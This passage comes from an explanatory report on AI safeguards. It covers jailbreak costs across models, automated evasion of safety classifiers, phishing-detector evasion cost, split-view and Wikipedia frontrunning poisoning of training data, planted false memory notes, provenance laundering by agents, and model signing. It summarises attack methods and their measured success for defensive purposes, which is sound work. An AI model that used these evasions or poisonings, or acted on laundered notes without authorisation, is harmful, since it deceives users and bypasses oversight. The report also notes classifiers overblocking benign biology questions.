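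The improvement was uneven. The institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, and basic methods that anyone could look up worked on some recent ones. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by one of the institute's researchers, Davies (2025) reports that getting past safeguards took 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also found open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can switch off any separate filter.

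More capable models were not reliably safer. In one public competition, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort each developer puts into its defences.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the nonprofit research group FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four models. It ran several hundred thousand prompts with a toolkit it built to combine known jailbreak techniques automatically. It then estimated what an attacker with the same toolkit would spend to find a method that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. For Grok 4.5, the estimate was $24 for cyberattacks and $58 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that worked in every subject tested. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the estimate was under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for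 Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

Like the poisoning prices in the previous section, these figures are incomplete. An attacker would first have to build a comparable toolkit, while an expert who learned from each failure could find many more ways past the defences. FAR.AI also warns that the two stronger models withstood only the attacks it ran. Still, a several-hundred-fold difference on one test is good evidence that a developer's defences can make cheap attacks expensive.

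An attacker who can choose among the four models pays the lowest price, so the $14,000 protects the public only to the extent that the stronger models can do harm that the weaker ones cannot. The company's situation is different because a dishonest supplier who wants an invoice approved has to get past the company's own assistant and can't use a weaker one elsewhere instead.

Expert hours also become a less useful measure once software can do the searching. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues describe an automated attack they developed that got past Constitutional Classifiers without human help. The attack set off many flags along the way, so they advise developers to monitor interactions in batches as well as one at a time. A filter's flags can therefore be useful even when the filter eventually fails, provided someone keeps and compares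 them.

Defenders can also respond after a failure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. A fix also needs testing. The Decoder reports that the UK institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

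All these comparisons are provisional, because the field has no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them across models, as the research organisation GovAI observes in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. Nobody can convert between hours of expert time, vulnerabilities per thousand attempts and estimated dollars, which measure different things.

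### What filters cost the defender

Checking one more item takes little computation. Anthropic estimates that its newest classifiers add about 1%, down from 23.7% for the first version. Developing and testing the safeguards takes far more. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100, a widely used AI chip, searching for universal jailbreaks. A developer such as OpenAI can spread the expense over a huge number of conversations, but a company that builds a filter for its own assistant cannot.

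False alarms are often a larger problem. The newest classifiers refused 0.05% of queries during a month of real traffic, which Anthropic compares with 0.38% for the first version. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for comparison, it refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop probably came from changes in training and settings rather than from the new design.

Because attacks are rare, even a filter with a low false-alarm rate can produce alarms that are nearly all false. Suppose a filter checks a million questions, ten of which are attacks, and flags 500, including nine of the attacks. It has caught 90% of the attacks, but 491 of its 500 alarms, or 98%, concern innocent people. If staff review every alarm, they may soon stop reading them carefully.

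A developer can miss fewer attacks by accepting more false alarms. Anthropic describes this choice as a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks as a precaution. The company gave Claude Fable 5 a wider margin for cybersecurity than earlier models had. It kept a wide margin for Fable 5.1 and acknowledges that the classifiers will still block some benign uses, though fewer than Fable 5's did at launch.

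Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with a classifier whose margin was so wide that it blocked almost all biology questions, including requests for help with a lab result or a school topic, and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic spent weeks rewriting the rules and retraining the classifier, and an update in August 2026 cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's tests.

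The classifier still diverts questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which leaves the model unsuitable for professional biology research. A vaccine researcher and someone developing a weapon may ask the same question, so even a better classifier cannot tell them apart from the question alone. Anthropic plans to solve this by giving approved researchers wider access, which is a systemic defence because the answer then depends on who is asking.

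### The cost floor

Evasion is easiest to study where attackers have a short list of possible changes, as with phishing detectors. Phishing sites imitate banks, shops or employers to collect passwords. A detector classifies each site from a list of features, such as where its links lead and how old its domain is.

Allagan and colleagues used a public benchmark of 11,055 websites, each with 30 features. Each feature is −1 if it suggests phishing, 0 if it is neutral and +1 if it suggests a legitimate site. They trained four common types of classifier on three quarters of the sites and tested them on the rest. The classifiers' AUCs ranged from 0.979 to 0.995. AUC is the chance that a classifier rates a random phishing site as more suspicious than a random legitimate one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

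The team then rated the effort each possible change would take. One unit stands for something a phishing operator can do within a day, such as changing the page's links or obtaining a new security certificate. Four units stand for a change that takes several weeks, such as building up a domain's reputation. Moving a feature from −1 to +1 counts as twice the effort of moving it one step. The simulated attacker could only remove suspicious signs, not add misleading ones. An attacker with more options would need the same effort or less.

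The minimal evasion cost, or MEC, of a phishing site is the lowest total cost of getting it accepted. If f is the classifier, x is a site that it has caught, and C(x → x′) is the total cost of changing x into x′, then

MEC(x) = the smallest C(x → x′) for which f(x′) = legitimate

A program can find this number exactly by trying combinations of changes in order of increasing total cost and stopping at the first one the classifier accepts. The team did this for 300 phishing sites that all four classifiers had caught, searching up to a total cost of 18 units.

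The median MEC was 2 for every classifier, although their accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 96.5%. At least half of the sites they caught could therefore get through with changes that take a day or two. Over 80% of the changes in the evasions with the lowest MEC affected three features, all quick to alter. For one classifier, these were the page's links, its security certificate and its handling of forms.

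Allagan and colleagues explain part of this result with a proposition about the cost floor. Let c be the cost of the attacker's cheapest single change. If a share α of the sites a classifier catches would each be accepted after one change costing c, then at least a share α of the caught sites have an MEC of c or less. If α is at least a half, the median MEC is also at most c.

For each of those sites, some change costing c succeeds. The MEC is the lowest cost of any successful change, so it cannot exceed c. These sites make up a share α of the total, so at least that share has an MEC of c or less. If α is at least half, the median MEC is also c or less.

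Suppose an old detector catches nine of ten phishing sites and a new one catches all ten. With either detector, six of the caught sites would pass if their operators replaced the certificate, which costs 1, while the others would need changes costing 4. The old detector therefore has six sites at 1 and three at 4, and the new one has six at 1 and four at 4. The median is 1 for both, so the new detector is more accurate but does not raise the typical attacker's cost.

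Now suppose the detector ignores any certificate less than three weeks old, so that obtaining a useful one costs 4. If the six sites have no cheaper way to pass, passing now costs every site 4, so the median is also 4. If they could also pass by changing their links at a cost of 2, the median rises only to 2. A feature that costs more to fake helps when it closes the cheapest route past the detector, but the attacker's cost rises only to that of the next cheapest route.

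The experiments showed the same pattern. For one of the classifiers, doubling the cost of all the quick changes raised the median MEC from 2 to 4, while doubling the cost of the slow ones left it at 2 because attackers had little reason to make them. The median also stayed at 2 when the team kept only eight features. Most of these were slow to change, but they included the certificate, and nearly all the lowest-cost evasions began with it. When the team then made it impossible to give the slow features a fully legitimate value, 17% to 19% of sites could no longer evade three of the classifiers within the cost limit, but every site could still evade the fourth.

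Reducing the number of features to eight also lowered the detectors' accuracy, to between 86.9% and 90.4%. A defender who relies only on features that are hard to fake may therefore catch fewer careless attackers, which is a good reason to keep the easily faked features as a first check and add ones that are harder to fake.

The proposition guarantees less than readers might infer from the experiments. With all 30 features, only about 31% of the caught sites could pass after a single change costing 1. The bound applies only to those sites, so it does not explain the median of 2, which is an experimental finding. When the team used only seven features of the page's presentation, the share was 62%, so the bound did fix the median at 1.

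Allagan and colleagues write that no classifier can raise the floor without a change in the features or costs, but their proposition covers only classifiers that many sites can evade with one cheap change. A classifier that depended less on the certificate could have a smaller α and avoid the bound. The choice of classifier made some difference in the experiments. The cost at which at least a quarter of the sites could evade the classifier was 1 unit for the simplest one and 2 units for the other three.

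The numbers also come from a single benchmark, which dates from 2015 and lacks many signals that modern detectors use. Allagan and colleagues assigned the costs themselves, based on how long each change takes, so an MEC of 2 cannot be converted into dollars. The ranking of the costs is more reliable than their size. The team cites research in which the median phishing campaign lasted less than 21 hours. An operator working that quickly can replace a certificate but cannot wait weeks for a domain to age.

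### Harm that leaves no mark in the text

A phishing site has suspicious features that its operator must spend resources to remove, but some harmful items have none. If an employee changes the hotel limit in the company's handbook from $180 to $280, the page keeps its format, vocabulary and tone, so a filter that inspects only the page has nothing to detect. To catch the change, someone would have to compare the new limit with the approved policy or find out who made the edit.

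An outside database can help a filter check established facts, but no ready-made database covers a company's own rules. The company could compile a list of approved limits for the filter to use, but it would then have to control who can change the list.

Bias can be harder to detect than falsehood, because every sentence may be true. Suppose the luggage marketer publishes a hundred accurate reviews of one brand's good products and never mentions its bad ones. No single review is wrong or even unusual, so a filter that judges one review at a time will miss the bias in which products were chosen. Comparing the whole collection with reviews from elsewhere might reveal the imbalance, and a record of who supplied each review could explain it.

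Improving a filter cannot help when an honest and a dishonest person would write exactly the same message. An email asking a company to send future payments to a new bank account could come from a supplier that has changed banks or from a fraudster. A filter that inspects only content must treat identical messages the same way, so it either lets the fraud through or blocks the honest request. The company can tell them apart only by checking the sender, for example by calling the supplier on a number it already has.

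How well filters stop jailbreaks is a poor guide to how well they stop data poisoning. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whoever writes them, and the dangerous meaning must appear somewhere in the conversation for the attacker to benefit. Poisoned data need not contain anything harmful in itself, so a person reading the examples one by one may see nothing wrong.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested one such attack against 11 defences that filter or rewrite training data. None reliably stopped it, even when the defender knew exactly how the attack worked. They recommend also tracking where data comes from and auditing both the dataset as a whole and the trained model.

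## Checking where data came from

Provenance is the record of where an item came from and what happened to it on the way. It can distinguish between identical items, which a content filter has to treat alike. People can easily expect too much of provenance, because a record that answers one question about an item can seem to answer others.

### Four claims about an item

Suppose the company's assistant retrieves a supplier's price list, which gives the price of a box of paper as $30. Staff could ask whether the file has changed since it arrived, whether the supplier issued it, whether that supplier's lists are usually right, and whether a box of paper costs $30. A yes to one question doesn't guarantee a yes to the next.

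| Claim | What can support it | How the next claim can still be false |
|---|---|---|
| The item is unchanged | A hash recorded earlier that matches the file | A fraudster wrote the file before anyone recorded the hash |
| It came from the named source | A signature that matches the supplier's public key | The supplier often sends out-of-date lists |
| The source is reliable | A comparison of the supplier's past lists with its invoices | A careful clerk mistyped this price |
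| The content is true | A call to the supplier, or the purchase of a box | |

Records and signatures can establish at most the first two claims, because they link a file to an earlier copy or to a key without checking the price. A source's reliability depends on how often it has been right. A log of which supplier sent which list makes that easier to work out, but somebody still has to find the errors.

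Organisations that promote provenance records accept this limit. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) writes standards for signed records attached to images, video and other files. Its principles rule out judging whether a file's provenance is "good" or "bad". Software that follows the standard checks only that the record's statements belong to the file, are correctly formed and have not been tampered with. The NSA also warns that these records alone do not show whether content is true. The records need not name a source, because C2PA forbids its standards from requiring the identity of whoever makes a statement. The expected users include human-rights defenders, who may have good reason to stay anonymous.

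*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) describes how a developer could use signed records in training. The creator of a dataset computes hashes of the data and labels, puts them in a file called a manifest along with a description of the dataset, and signs the file. Before training, the developer verifies the signature and recomputes the hashes. For a large dataset, the creator hashes fixed-length chunks so that the developer can check several at once. The same system covers training software and finished models.

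Manifests can also refer to one another and together form a graph of what went into what. A developer can follow the graph backwards from a strange prediction to the datasets behind it, or forwards from a poisoned dataset to every model trained on it. Provenance therefore helps with cleaning up after an attack, even one that did not show up in any record at the time. For the same purpose, the NSA recommends a signed database where people can add entries but not alter old ones, and where whoever changes the data signs the change.

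Even the first claim depends on a strong hash function and a good reference copy. Stokes and colleagues observed that people who published training data rarely offered more than an MD5 hash on a website. *Trainwreck* (2023), a study of an attack that quietly lowers an image classifier's accuracy, warns that an attacker may be able to make a poisoned file match the original's MD5 hash. It recommends SHA-256 or SHA-512, along with a copy of the data that defenders know is clean.

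### Links whose contents can change

In 2023, most large image datasets did not even let downloaders check whether the images had changed. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how cheaply an attacker could exploit this.

LAION-400M lists the web addresses of about 400 million images, with a caption for each. Curators of such datasets publish lists instead of images partly because of copyright, privacy and the space images take up. In the largest version of DataComp, a benchmark for choosing training images, the list takes up 3 terabytes and the images take up 450.

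Some datasets are distributed as lists of captions and links to images, so a downloader may receive a different image from the one the curator saw. Carlini and colleagues call attacks that exploit this difference "split-view poisoning". They focused on attackers who buy lapsed domains. The new owner of a domain can change the images but not the captions, which are in the list itself.

At July 2023 prices, domains that hosted 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, cost less than $60 a year. Older datasets had a larger share of their images on expired domains. The share was 6.5% for PubFig, a collection of faces from 2010, and 0.7% for LAION-400M, which came out in 2021. New datasets were vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would have bought control of about 0.1% of its images. Its curators had spent almost a year compiling the list, and some domains had lapsed in the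 meantime.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the team bought six lapsed domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. The team answered each request with an error message instead of an image, so they poisoned nothing. To exclude ordinary web crawlers, they counted a visitor as a downloader only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains and those images made up at least half of its requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

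Control over some images helps an attacker only if those images change the trained model. The team tested this on a private copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) without changing the captions, then trained a model that matches images with text. In 60% of cases, the model gave the targeted image the wrong label the team had chosen. Another version of the attack, meant to make a safety filter flag a particular image as indecent, worked more than 90% of the time. Both versions needed images with suitable captions, and the team budgeted up to $1,000 for the domains that hosted them. The well-known $60 figure is therefore the price of controlling some images, which is only part of the cost of a working attack.

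Carlini and colleagues also checked whether someone had already done this by looking for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one in Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset of 3.3 million images, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. They found none in a sample of several thousand domains from LAION-400M.

In their other attack, which they call frontrunning, an editor changes a Wikipedia page shortly before the twice-monthly copy. In 2022 the copying was so regular that an outsider could predict, to within about half an hour, when most articles would be copied. From this pattern and 18 months of past edits, the team estimated that an attacker could have got a change into the copy for 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits themselves, and they expected limits on rapid editing to lower the real figure. Of the other languages they studied, 63%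 were easier to poison than English, largely because smaller editions take less time to copy and are more predictable. Estimates for the other languages ranged from about 1% to 25%.

### Published hashes and delayed copies

A curator can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a hash of each image next to its address. If x is the image that the curator saw, x′ is the image that a downloader receives and H is the hash function, the downloader keeps the image only when

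H(x′) = H(x)

With a strong hash function, this test stops the new owner of a domain from substituting a different image, but it also rejects images that an honest website has resized, cropped or re-encoded. Carlini and colleagues compared Conceptual Captions 3M as downloaded in 2018 with what the same addresses returned in 2023. About 2.9 million addresses still returned an image, but only 1.1 million of those images matched the originals. A developer who enforced the hashes would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the images still available. The team had searched this dataset for attacks and found nothing worse than advertisements, so nearly all of the discarded images were probably harmless.

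A perceptual hash, which gives similar results for images that look alike, would save many of these images. But it would also remove most of the protection, because an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches. Curators can also refresh the list of hashes. BABL AI's *NSA, CISA, and Allies Release Joint Guidance on Securing Data for AI* reports that the agencies want curators to scrape their sources again at regular intervals. New hashes would match more of the images, but the curator would have to inspect the newly scraped images before approving their hashes, since an attacker might have planted some of them in the meantime.

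Frontrunning calls for a different defence, one that gives volunteers time to revert a bad edit before the copy becomes final. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over a longer period. An attacker who can't predict when an article's turn will come has to keep the edit in place throughout. If volunteers take a time Δ to revert an edit and the copying takes a time T, then

share of articles protected = 1 − Δ/T

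If Δ is 2.5 hours, the average for English Wikipedia, and T is 24 hours, the share is about 90%. An attacker who used many accounts to restore the edit after each reversion would lower the share.

Alternatively, Wikipedia could copy each page, wait, and then apply any corrections that trusted moderators made during the wait. Carlini and colleagues estimate that extending the wait from 5 minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%, so the copy would contain a fifth as many. Wikipedia should ignore other people's edits during the wait, since an attacker could use them to delete good text.

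Both methods work only if someone eventually notices the bad edit. An attacker could choose an article that few people watch, or make a change that looks correct to a human reader. General collections of web pages, such as Common Crawl, have no moderators and no earlier version that is known to be good. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a developer might accept an image and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. This rule would force an attacker to control many sites, but it would also exclude anything that only one site has published.

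### What datasets do now

After the team told the maintainers about the attacks, those responsible for six of the ten datasets began publishing SHA-256 hashes of their images. Four of the six datasets come from LAION and the other two belong to the Conceptual Captions family, so only a few organisations changed their practice.

Hashes also help only if downloaders check them. A later version of PubFig added hashes, and FaceScrub, another collection of faces, also included them. The team examined the six most popular download programs for each dataset and found that only one of the six could check hashes. They therefore added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

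Not all later datasets included hashes. MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, three large datasets released after the first version of the paper, had none when Carlini and colleagues revised it. DataComp users still have to download images from links. Nobody appears to have surveyed current practice in 2025 or 2026, so the share of developers who verify what they download is unknown.

Datasets small enough to distribute whole can avoid the problem. *ScatSpotter* (2024), a collection of photographs of dog droppings, encourages researchers to refer to the data by a hash of its contents instead of a web address. Any change to the files changes the hash, so other researchers can confirm that they have the version a paper used.

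Users of a published list of hashes must still trust its curator. An attacker who takes over the curator's account could send selected users a poisoned list with matching hashes. Carlini and colleagues propose a public log of lists and hashes, modelled on the logs that browsers use to detect false website certificates, so that users can confirm that everyone received the same list.

### False statements in an agent's memory

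Hash checks can't detect a note that an attacker has just planted in an agent's memory, because they compare an item with an earlier version of itself and the new note has none. If the note is false, it can affect every later session on the same subject.

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) measured the damage in August 2026 using Aegis, open-source memory software from Karunanidhi's own company. The test used LongMemEval, a benchmark in which the answer to each question is in about 50 past conversations. Aegis retrieves the 15 notes that best match the question, and a language model answers from those notes alone. For each of 120 questions, another model invented a plausible wrong answer and wrote three short exchanges that stated it as fact. In one example, the user has 20 Spotify playlists, but that model wrote that the user has 15. The 360 false notes made up 1.2% of the memory.

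Accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300. A false note ranked first for every question, and false notes took up 20% of the retrieved material, or three places in fifteen, so Aegis must have retrieved nearly every false note it held.

Aegis screens each note before storing it, but it rejected none of the 360. Its screening is reasonably good at detecting indirect prompt injections, which it was designed for. In its strongest configuration, it caught 83.2% of a set of them and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained suspicious words. But the false notes contained no instructions, only ordinary sentences with the wrong content, like the altered hotel limit in the company's handbook.

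The attack was also about as simple as possible. The model wrote the notes in one pass, and nobody tested different versions to see which would rank highest, so a more persistent attacker would probably do better. However, the model had the questions in advance and reused their wording, which may be realistic for an assistant with a well-known job.

### The arithmetic of a trust penalty

Aegis has another defence for when it retrieves notes. Every note carries a trust label that records which channel it arrived by. The user's messages count as internal, while web pages, tool output and notes from other agents count as untrusted. A label is a weak form of the second of the four claims, because it identifies a channel and not necessarily an author. It doesn't show whether the note is true.

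Aegis ranks notes by a weighted sum:

score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust + other terms

Similarity measures how closely the note matches the question and cannot exceed 1. Trust is 0 for an untrusted note and 0.7 for an internal one. The weights w_s and w_t set how much each counts. If the other terms are equal, an internal note loses w_s points for every unit by which the untrusted note is more similar, and gains 0.7 × w_t for its label. It therefore ranks higher as long as

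similarity advantage of the untrusted note < 0.7 × w_t / w_s

Both sides are in units of similarity, but the penalty, 0.7 × w_t, is in units of score. The two units are easy to confuse. On average, the false notes had a similarity advantage of 0.32 over the genuine evidence. The table shows the effect of this advantage with the weights that Aegis shipped with and with a heavier trust weight that Karunanidhi tried next.

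| | Shipped weights | Heavier trust weight |
|---|---|---|
| w_s | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| w_t | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Penalty for an untrusted note (score) | 0.105 | 0.245 |
| Advantage that the penalty can offset (similarity) | 0.175 | 0.544 |
| Value of the false notes' 0.32 advantage (score) | 0.192 | 0.144 |
| Accuracy under attack | 0.317 | 0.475 |

With the shipped weights, the false notes gained 0.192 from their wording and lost 0.105 for their label, so they still had an advantage. Accuracy was 0.317, compared with 0.300 without any penalty, a difference that could easily be chance. With the heavier weight, the penalty exceeded the gain and accuracy improved, but it stayed far below the original 0.850.

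In this test every false note was labelled untrusted and everything else was labelled internal, so the label happened to separate false from true perfectly. Karunanidhi built two more versions of the memory to see what would happen when the label did not match the truth so neatly.

One version added the same false notes to a memory in which about 19% of the material was harmless but untrusted, so about 94% of the untrusted notes were now harmless. The heavier weight still raised accuracy from 0.3167 to 0.7000. Part of the gain was incidental, because none of the harmless untrusted notes contained an answer and ranking them lower also removed distractions.

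The other version had no false notes, but Karunanidhi labelled the notes that held the answers as untrusted. Without the penalty, accuracy was 0.8583. With the heavier weight, it fell to 0.0417 because Aegis retrieved none of the notes that held the answers. The model then declined to answer in 96.2% of its responses.

The formula explains the collapse. To outrank an internal note with a similarity of 0.5, an untrusted note would need a similarity above 1.044, which is impossible. Each memory held about 250 notes on related subjects, so there were always enough internal notes to fill all 15 places, even though none contained the answer.

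The company's assistant could easily have this problem. It gets current prices only from suppliers' emails and websites, which arrive through untrusted channels, so a heavy penalty would keep it from finding the notes it needs. Few systems would depend on untrusted notes for everything. Karunanidhi expects the loss to be proportional, so a system with 10% of its evidence in untrusted notes would be unable to answer about 10% of the questions it otherwise could.

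Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would work in this kind of formula, because any weight large enough to stop an attacker who can choose the wording would also shut out honest untrusted notes. The study infers this from the arithmetic and from one memory system, and it tried only two settings. The heavier weight also did not shut notes out completely in the original test, where false notes still took 8.8% of the places.

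The study proposes reserving places by source instead. For example, untrusted notes might always get exactly two of the 15 places. An attacker could not fill the results with well-worded lies, and the only evidence on a subject would not be left out because it was labelled untrusted.

Karunanidhi did not build this. The attack used three false notes per question, so a limit of three untrusted notes would have let them all in. A lower limit would admit fewer, but well-worded false notes would probably displace honest untrusted notes from the reserved places. Reserved places would cap the damage, but the company would still need a way to choose among its untrusted notes.

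### How an agent can lose a trust label

An agent can make a trust label wrong just by taking notes, and a wrong label gives no protection. Many agents store short summaries instead of the full text of what they read. Suppose a software supplier writes on its website that most customers approve renewals automatically, and an agent reads the page and saves the note "Renewals: approve automatically." A month later, the note looks like company policy. If the memory software labels notes by who wrote them, this one is labelled as the agent's own, even though its content came from the supplier.

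Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, measured how often agents' memory notes present outside material as the user's own history, usual procedure or confirmation, which they call laundering. They had several small open models turn outside material into memory notes, using a prompt that asked for helpful notes but did not mention tracking sources. In scenarios based on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle banking, travel and office tasks, between 95.8% and 100% of the notes misattributed outside material to the user in this way.

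Laundered notes often led to a harmful action. In one set of invented scenarios, notes written by a 14-billion-parameter model led to an unauthorised action 93.3% of the time. A content filter cut this to 20%, but it also blocked half of the legitimate actions. The filter made no difference on a set of more indirect attacks, because summarising had already removed the wording it screened for.

Xu and colleagues propose that a summary should never have more authority than its sources. For each claim in a note,

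authority of the claim ≤ lowest authority among the sources that support it

The software stores these labels separately from the text of the note, so the model that writes the summary cannot change them. The words "confirmed by the user" in a note have no effect unless the software has recorded a real confirmation. Before each action, a fixed program compares the authority of the relevant notes with the risk of the action. An untrusted note is enough for looking something up, but a purchase or a change of password needs the user's confirmation. When the labels were intact, this program stopped every unauthorised high-risk action in the tests.

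The rule is deliberately cautious, and an attacker might be able to exploit that. If a summary draws the same claim from an employee and from an untrusted page, the claim gets the page's lower authority. An attacker could therefore repeat a company's real policies on a website that the assistant reads, making the assistant ask for confirmations it would not otherwise need.

### Fixing the label when an item arrives

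Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, set out in June 2026 to show which kinds of defence can survive laundering at all. Louck considers three ways for untrusted material to gain authority:

- An agent rewrites the material in its own words.
- A trusted tool repeats material that it took from an untrusted source.
- An attacker plants the same claim in several places, so that the copies seem to confirm one another.

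Let D(x) be the authority that a defence D gives to an item x, and let τ stand for any series of these steps. Louck calls the defence malleable if, for some x and τ,

D(τ(x)) > D(x)

Louck states three theorems about a simplified agent that writes, retrieves and acts on memories. The attacker can raise a memory's authority without the consent of anyone trustworthy. In this model, an action is unsafe if it has real consequences, such as a payment, and relies on untrusted memory that nobody has properly approved.

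The first claim is that any defence is malleable, and permits an unsafe action, if it judges an item by its content or by links to its sources that depend on that content. The second is that an unsafe action is possible if the system does not fix each item's label when the item is written. The third is that three measures together prevent any unsafe action unless the user freshly authorises that particular action. The system labels each item by the channel it came through, passes the label on to everything derived from the item, and raises an item's authority only when at least two independent trusted parties confirm it.

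Suppose an email asks the company to pay a supplier through a new bank account. The assistant's notes on the email remain untrusted however often it summarises the email, and five more emails with the same account number don't make that number trusted. The assistant could pay if both the company's own supplier register and the bank confirmed the account, or if an employee approved that payment. Louck ties such an approval to the payee and the amount and lets the system use it only once, so nobody can use it for another payment.

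Louck checked the theorems with a model checker, a program that goes through every state a system can reach. To keep the number of states finite, the model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two confirmations. For the third theorem, the program found no unsafe action in any of the 3,270 reachable states. It also confirmed that no single step leads from a state that meets the safety conditions to one that breaks them, which is the main part of a proof for systems of any size. Louck argued by hand that this result doesn't depend on the number of slots or sessions, but there is no complete machine-checked proof of the general case yet.

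The second theorem shows only that Louck's design needs labelling at the moment of writing. The checker found an unsafe action after Louck switched that feature off, but this does not rule out a quite different design that would work without it.

All the theorems also assume that the labels are initially correct. The software must identify each channel correctly, and the attacker must not be able to forge a label, break the cryptography or approve actions in the user's name. If an attacker took over a trusted tool, its false claims would carry a trusted label, so Louck requires two confirmations.

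The confirming parties must also be independent of each other. In tests on three models, attacks never succeeded when the attacker took over one trusted party, but succeeded 67% of the time when the attacker took over two independent ones. Attacks succeeded just as often against two parties that relied on the same provider if the software counted them separately, but never when it treated them as one. The company would therefore have to know which of its data sources share a supplier.

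Louck also compared the design with other kinds of defence on eight leading models. The figures are the percentage of attacks that led to a harmful action.

| Defence | Direct attack | Attack with laundering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 |
| Judging the content of each memory | 0 | 68 |
| Following links back to the sources | 0 | 47 |
| Access controls that assume the memory is clean | 84 | 68 |
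| Louck's design | 0 | 0 |

Louck wrote the rules that represent the competing defences, so these figures show how such rules behave, not how any particular product would perform. The zeros for Louck's own design arise largely because it is built to refuse every action that rests on unconfirmed untrusted material. It is more informative that the design allowed every legitimate action that had two confirmations. When Louck removed confirmation by trusted parties, the share of tasks completed in a related test fell from 96% to 77%. Legitimate actions without two confirmations need the user's approval, and nobody has measured how often an ordinary company has two independent sources for a routine payment.

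The design controls the assistant's actions but does not control its answers, so an untrusted note can still make it quote the wrong price for paper. Louck reports that this kind of bias remained high under every defence in the tests. The theorems therefore do not solve Karunanidhi's problem, in which the harm was a wrong answer. Confirmation can also fail, because two independent parties can both be mistaken about a price.

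## Supply-chain controls for models and software

Labelling every note correctly does little good if someone has replaced the model that processes the notes. The company's assistant runs on another firm's model, distributed through a public hub (a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face), and on software libraries maintained by strangers. Supply-chain controls help the company confirm that its files are the ones the makers meant to release, and learn something about how the makers produced them.

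### From the maker to the user

*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) compares a model with a software package. Training data corresponds roughly to the components a programmer takes from other people, and training code to source code. Training corresponds to the build, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, and the finished model to the package that users install.

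Attackers have already interfered at several of these stages. According to press reports from October 2024, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, fired an intern for interfering with a model's training. Attackers have also compromised components of PyTorch, a popular machine learning library. Researchers found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which would have let a stranger upload models under the owners' names. People have also published models under names that resemble those of well-known organisations.

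Each control covers only part of the route to the user.

| Stage | What can go wrong | Control | What the control leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Someone changes the data or the code | Attestation of training | The recorded data may already contain poison |
| Assembling the software | A library contains malicious code | Bill of materials (a machine-readable list of components) | Flaws that nobody has reported |
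| Publishing | An intruder uses the maker's account | Public log of signatures | The maker may not watch the log |
| Storage on the hub | Someone replaces a file | Signature | The user may not check it |
| Choosing a model | The user picks a copy with a similar name | Signature from a signer the user expects | The user may expect the wrong signer |
| Updating | The hub delivers a version the company has not tested | Pinned version | The approved version may have flaws |
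| Loading | The file runs malicious code | Safe file format | The parameters may contain a backdoor |

### Pinned versions and safe file formats

A program that downloads the latest version of a model from a hub gets whatever the publisher's account uploaded last, even if the organisation using it tested a different version. Pinning restricts the program to one exact version, preferably identified by its hash. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the Australian Signals Directorate, recommends that organisations keep a registry of model versions they have verified, tested and approved. Pinning also preserves old flaws, so someone has to decide when to test and approve a newer version.

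An approved file can still be dangerous to load. Many model files use pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object. The loading program follows those instructions, which can include any command an attacker chooses. Other formats, such as Safetensors, store the parameters as plain numbers with no instructions to run. The Australian guidance recommends using such a format, or a loading option that accepts only parameters, and says these rarely have significant downsides.

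Scanning pickle files for malicious code is weaker protection than using a safe format. The guidance cites 2025 research in which malicious model files kept reaching popular sharing platforms without triggering their security checks. A safe format prevents attackers from hiding code in the file, so defenders don't have to detect it. But it doesn't protect against malicious code in a separate script, or against a backdoor in the parameters, which works equally well in either format.

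### How a maker signs a model

Pinning a hash ensures that the company keeps getting the same file, but not that the file came from the maker. For that, the maker has to sign it. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format for such signatures, which an industry body called the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published in June 2025. A maker can use it with Sigstore, a public signing service that programmers already use for open-source software. The steps are as follows:

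1. The signing program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the parameters, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest.
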